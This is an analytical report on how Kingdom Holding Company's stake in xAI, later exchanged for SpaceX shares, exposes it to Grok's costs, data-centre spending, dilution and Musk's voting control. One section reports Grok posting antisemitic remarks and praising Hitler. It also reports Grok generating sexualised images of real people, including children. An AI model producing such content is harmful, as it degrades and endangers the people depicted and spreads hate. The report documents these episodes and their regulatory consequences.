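Until February 2026, KHC owned about 1.8% of XAI Holdings, whose only businesses were X and xAI. It then exchanged those shares for about 0.34% of SpaceX, where X and xAI made up a fifth of the value. KHC's proportional share of every $10 billion that the owner of X and xAI spends on AI fell from about $180 million to $34 million. KHC gave up most of its interest in Grok and received an interest in SpaceX's rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink.

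The 0.34% figure is based on the number of SpaceX shares before the June listing. By 15 October there were 13.58 billion shares, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), so KHC's stake of 42.4 million shares fell to 0.31% of the total, and its share of each $10 billion fell to $31 million.

AI spending has grown almost as fast as KHC's percentage stake has shrunk. The AI businesses spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed SpaceX's prospectus. KHC's 1.8% share of that was about $230 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, they spent $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). KHC's share of that was $51 million, or a little over $200 million a year at the same pace.

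### How gains and losses reach KHC

SpaceX is responsible for its own debts, fines and damages, so the most KHC can lose is the value of its shares. SpaceX's results affect KHC mainly through the share price and through dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. KHC has no dividends to help offset a loss, because SpaceX does not expect to pay any in the foreseeable future.

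Changes in SpaceX's share price matter far more to KHC than its proportional share of any one quarter's loss. SpaceX's AI unit lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and KHC's share of that was about $4 million. But SpaceX's shares fell 11% after it published those results, its first as a listed company, and 11% of the end-June value of KHC's stake is about $800 million. Investors were pricing in years of future spending and profit, in SpaceX's other businesses as well as AI.

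SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding software, is an example of dilution. SpaceX's June prospectus, the *S-1/A*, describes an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in new SpaceX shares, and SpaceX later announced the purchase. Between the listing and mid-October, the number of SpaceX shares rose by about 505 million. The banks that handled the listing had an option on up to 83 million of these. The remaining 420 million or so is close to what $60 billion would buy at the October share price of about $146, so the Cursor purchase very probably explains most of the increase.

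Those extra shares reduced KHC's percentage stake by about 3%. KHC loses nothing if Cursor is worth $60 billion, since it now owns 0.31% of Cursor. If Cursor were worth half that, KHC's share of the overpayment would be about $94 million.

### Grok's conduct and the legal results

In July 2025, four months after the merger of X and xAI, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI removed posts and apologised, blaming a change to the chatbot's instructions. Around the turn of the year, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised images.

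The second episode had much wider legal consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks. The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened investigations the same month. Gerut (2026) noted the blocks in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* and added that Musk did not mention Grok when he announced the deal.

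In June, regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and abroad were still investigating SpaceX over allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent, or sexualised content involving children. SpaceX was also defending proposed class actions over the same allegations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the main privacy regulator for SpaceX's AI business in Europe, had opened a large inquiry in February into Grok's use of personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission was examining how several companies, including SpaceX, test the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

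Several of the warnings about Grok in SpaceX's prospectus describe things that had already happened, including the loss of access to some markets. This makes them more informative than most prospectus warnings, which usually cover almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. SpaceX also accepts that two features, a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, carry a higher risk of explicit content and non-consensual imagery. It offers them to give users more freedom, so part of the risk results from a product decision.

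SpaceX has set aside small sums for lawsuits relative to its size. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* gives a figure of $530 million at the end of 2025, partly for complaints about sexualised images. In August 2026 the figure was more than $350 million (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). Only part of that amount relates to Grok's images, because it also covers privacy and patent cases. KHC's proportional share of the August figure is about $1.1 million.

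A large European fine would have little effect on this. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. At SpaceX's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum would be about $2.3 billion, and KHC's share would be $7 million. Losing access to a large market, or to the Apple and Google app stores, could do more damage, because investors would also lower their expectations of Grok's growth. SpaceX lists removal from the app stores among its risks.

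The value of KHC's stake rose despite both episodes. The price of an XAI Holdings share more than doubled between March 2025 and February 2026, by which time both episodes were public. It might have risen further without them, and Musk set the price on both dates. But investors also put $20 billion into xAI in its Series E round, which closed in January while regulators were beginning to respond to the images.

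### The Colossus data centres

xAI trains Grok at Colossus, a data centre that it opened in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and at the newer Colossus II nearby. Both rely heavily on gas turbines for electricity. In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue xAI for running turbines in Memphis without air pollution permits. The county health department approved 15 turbines the following month, and opponents later turned to the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX acknowledges that its expansion depends on gas supplies, turbines and regulators who allow them to be used at this scale. A lost permit could therefore delay new capacity, which would matter more to KHC than the cost of a penalty.

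SpaceX no longer uses all this capacity for Grok. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two sites to Anthropic, the maker of the rival chatbot Claude. After a reduced fee for the first two months, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $44 billion from July 2026. Google and Reflection AI also rent capacity, according to ICT Business' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*.

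The rentals have greatly improved the AI segment's results. Its revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second and $813 million a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, of which Starlink and related services made $2.37 billion, so the AI and space segments together made about $0.4 billion. The space segment lost $542 million in the second quarter, so the AI segment was probably profitable in the third, after an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025.

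At the full monthly fee, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, which is half of the AI segment's revenue and a quarter of SpaceX's. The rest of the segment's revenue comes from Grok, X, Cursor and the other customers. Because SpaceX also earns money from one of Grok's rivals, KHC now depends less on whether people choose Grok and more on a single contract. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice now that the first three months have passed. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the chips for its own models, but it would lose the rent until it found another customer.

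According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argued that the buildout needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX does not publish how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers. If most of its customers are AI companies, a fall in AI investment would reduce demand for its data centres and weaken Grok's prospects at the same time.

### Paying for the buildout

SpaceX invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter, 84% of it in AI. Analysts expect its total investment to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, according to figures Melissa Otto of S&P Global gave Gerut. SpaceX raised about $75 billion at its listing, partly for AI computing, and held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, excluding its marketable securities. Without income from operations, that cash would cover about two and a half quarters of investment at the third-quarter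 rate.

Borrowing will probably cover much of the difference. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, and Otto's figures show debt reaching $350 billion in 2029. Her figures start from $50.7 billion for 2025, so she must be using a broader definition of debt than SpaceX does. Lenders have first claim on the company's assets, so more borrowing would make KHC's stake riskier without diluting it. Issuing shares would dilute the stake but make it less risky.

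Some of the money will go to data centres in orbit, which Musk expects to become the cheapest source of AI computing within two to three years. SpaceX is more cautious in its prospectus. Nobody has operated AI computing in orbit, and engineers could not easily repair or upgrade equipment there. KHC's 0.31% stake gives it a small interest in this plan, whether or not it would have chosen to invest in it.

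### Humain's investment

Humain, another Saudi investor, has a more direct part in the data centres than KHC. It is an AI company owned by the PIF, which is also KHC's second-largest shareholder. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans to build a data centre of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia and to make Grok available across the country. In February 2026, Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's Series E round. Its xAI shares then became SpaceX shares.

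Tesla's investment in the same round shows roughly what Humain received. Tesla's $2 billion of xAI stock became 18.99 million SpaceX shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). At the same rate, about $105 a share, Humain's $3 billion would have become about 28.5 million shares. KHC has 42.4 million shares, which it bought for a total of $900 million.

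The price is also about $75 per XAI Holdings share, the same as in KHC's accounts for the end of 2025. KHC could therefore have relied on a funding round that included outside investors, not only on the price Musk set when SpaceX bought the company.

Humain holds fewer shares in Musk's AI business than KHC but probably has more commercial influence over it. Humain can offer sites, electricity and Saudi customers, which xAI needs to expand in Saudi Arabia. KHC's investment gives it no comparable role in building or running data centres. The PIF has a stake in both companies, but that does not give KHC a say in Humain's project.

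### What KHC's shares allow it to decide

SpaceX has two classes of common stock. Class A shares, which KHC holds, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. The table uses the prospectus's share counts for the period immediately after the listing. Musk owns shares of both classes, so his Class A shares are included in both of the first two rows.

| Holder | Shares | Portion of all shares | Portion of votes |
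|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 6.07 billion | 46.4% | 82.4% |
| All Class A holders | 7.38 billion | 56.4% | 11.5% |
| KHC | 42.4 million | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| KHC and the Private Office | about 79 million | 0.60% | 0.12% |

Class B holders alone elect a majority of SpaceX's board, and Musk owns about 92% of that class. He can also decide the election of the other directors as long as he holds more than half of all votes. Because Musk controls the company, stock exchange rules do not require most of its directors to be independent. Its bylaws also restrict shareholder lawsuits and require arbitration for some claims.

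In its accounts, Kingdom Holding Company (KHC) treated XAI Holdings, and then SpaceX, as an ordinary financial investment, which suggests that it has no board seat or other special right to influence the company. An investor that can take part in a company's main decisions, often through a board seat, normally has to account for it as an associate and record a share of its profits. KHC lists the hotel group Accor as an associate although it owns only 6.8% of it. KHC describes its general approach as "active involvement with portfolio companies", but its accounts imply that it does not claim significant influence over XAI Holdings or SpaceX.

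Larger institutions have had little success in changing SpaceX's voting structure. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and several public financial controllers objected to the plans before SpaceX published them. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's 20 May filing contained every provision they had criticised. The June version still had unequal voting rights.

SpaceX is also evaluating a possible combination with Tesla, according to its October filing. Such a deal could change KHC's exposure as much as the last one did, by giving it a smaller percentage of a larger company that also makes cars. KHC's votes could not affect whether SpaceX approved the deal.

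### KHC's record on AI safety

KHC's annual report for 2025 treats AI mainly as an investment opportunity. Its chapter on risk covers share prices, interest rates, currencies, credit, liquidity and late payments to regulators. The chapter does not cover Grok's conduct, although regulators had begun investigating it before KHC published the report. The most detailed examples in the chapter on environmental, social and governance matters come from hotels.

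KHC comes closest to the subject in its letter to shareholders, which promises "responsible deployment" of AI in reference to raising productivity and creating value. The chief financial officer mentions debates about AI, but only about valuations and how quickly companies will adopt it. KHC's public statements about the stake have dealt with its size, its value and the partnership with Musk. They contain no sign that KHC has asked for changes to Grok or set conditions on its investment.

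Grok's legal costs are tiny relative to KHC's stake, which is one argument for leaving Grok out of the risk chapter. That argument is weaker for 2025 because, before the exchange for SpaceX shares, a serious loss of users or markets would have harmed the whole investment.

### Whether the prince has private influence

A large early backer can influence a founder without votes or a board seat by telephoning him, offering or withholding money for the next round, and supporting or criticising him in public. The main evidence that Prince Alwaleed has such influence is his statement that he had requested the merger of X and xAI. He has known Musk for years, and in 2022 he and KHC spared Musk from having to find $1.89 billion in cash for Twitter. KHC says the prince's relationships give it access to investments that are not widely available.

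Access to a funding round is different from a say in how the company behaves. The merger is also weak evidence that the prince put pressure on Musk, because Musk had his own reasons to want it and the prince stood to gain from it. Stronger evidence would be Musk doing something he did not already want to do. In April 2022 the prince publicly rejected Musk's offer of $54.20 per Twitter share as too low. Musk did not raise the offer, and three weeks later the prince agreed to exchange his shares at that price.

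Any influence the prince had was probably greatest when Musk needed private investors. KHC supplied a fifteenth of the money in two xAI funding rounds, while SpaceX's listing raised about $75 billion. KHC could still threaten to sell once the lock-up ends, but it owns only about 0.5% of the Class A shares. The prince may be able to get Musk's attention about Grok, but neither he nor KHC has said publicly that they have tried.
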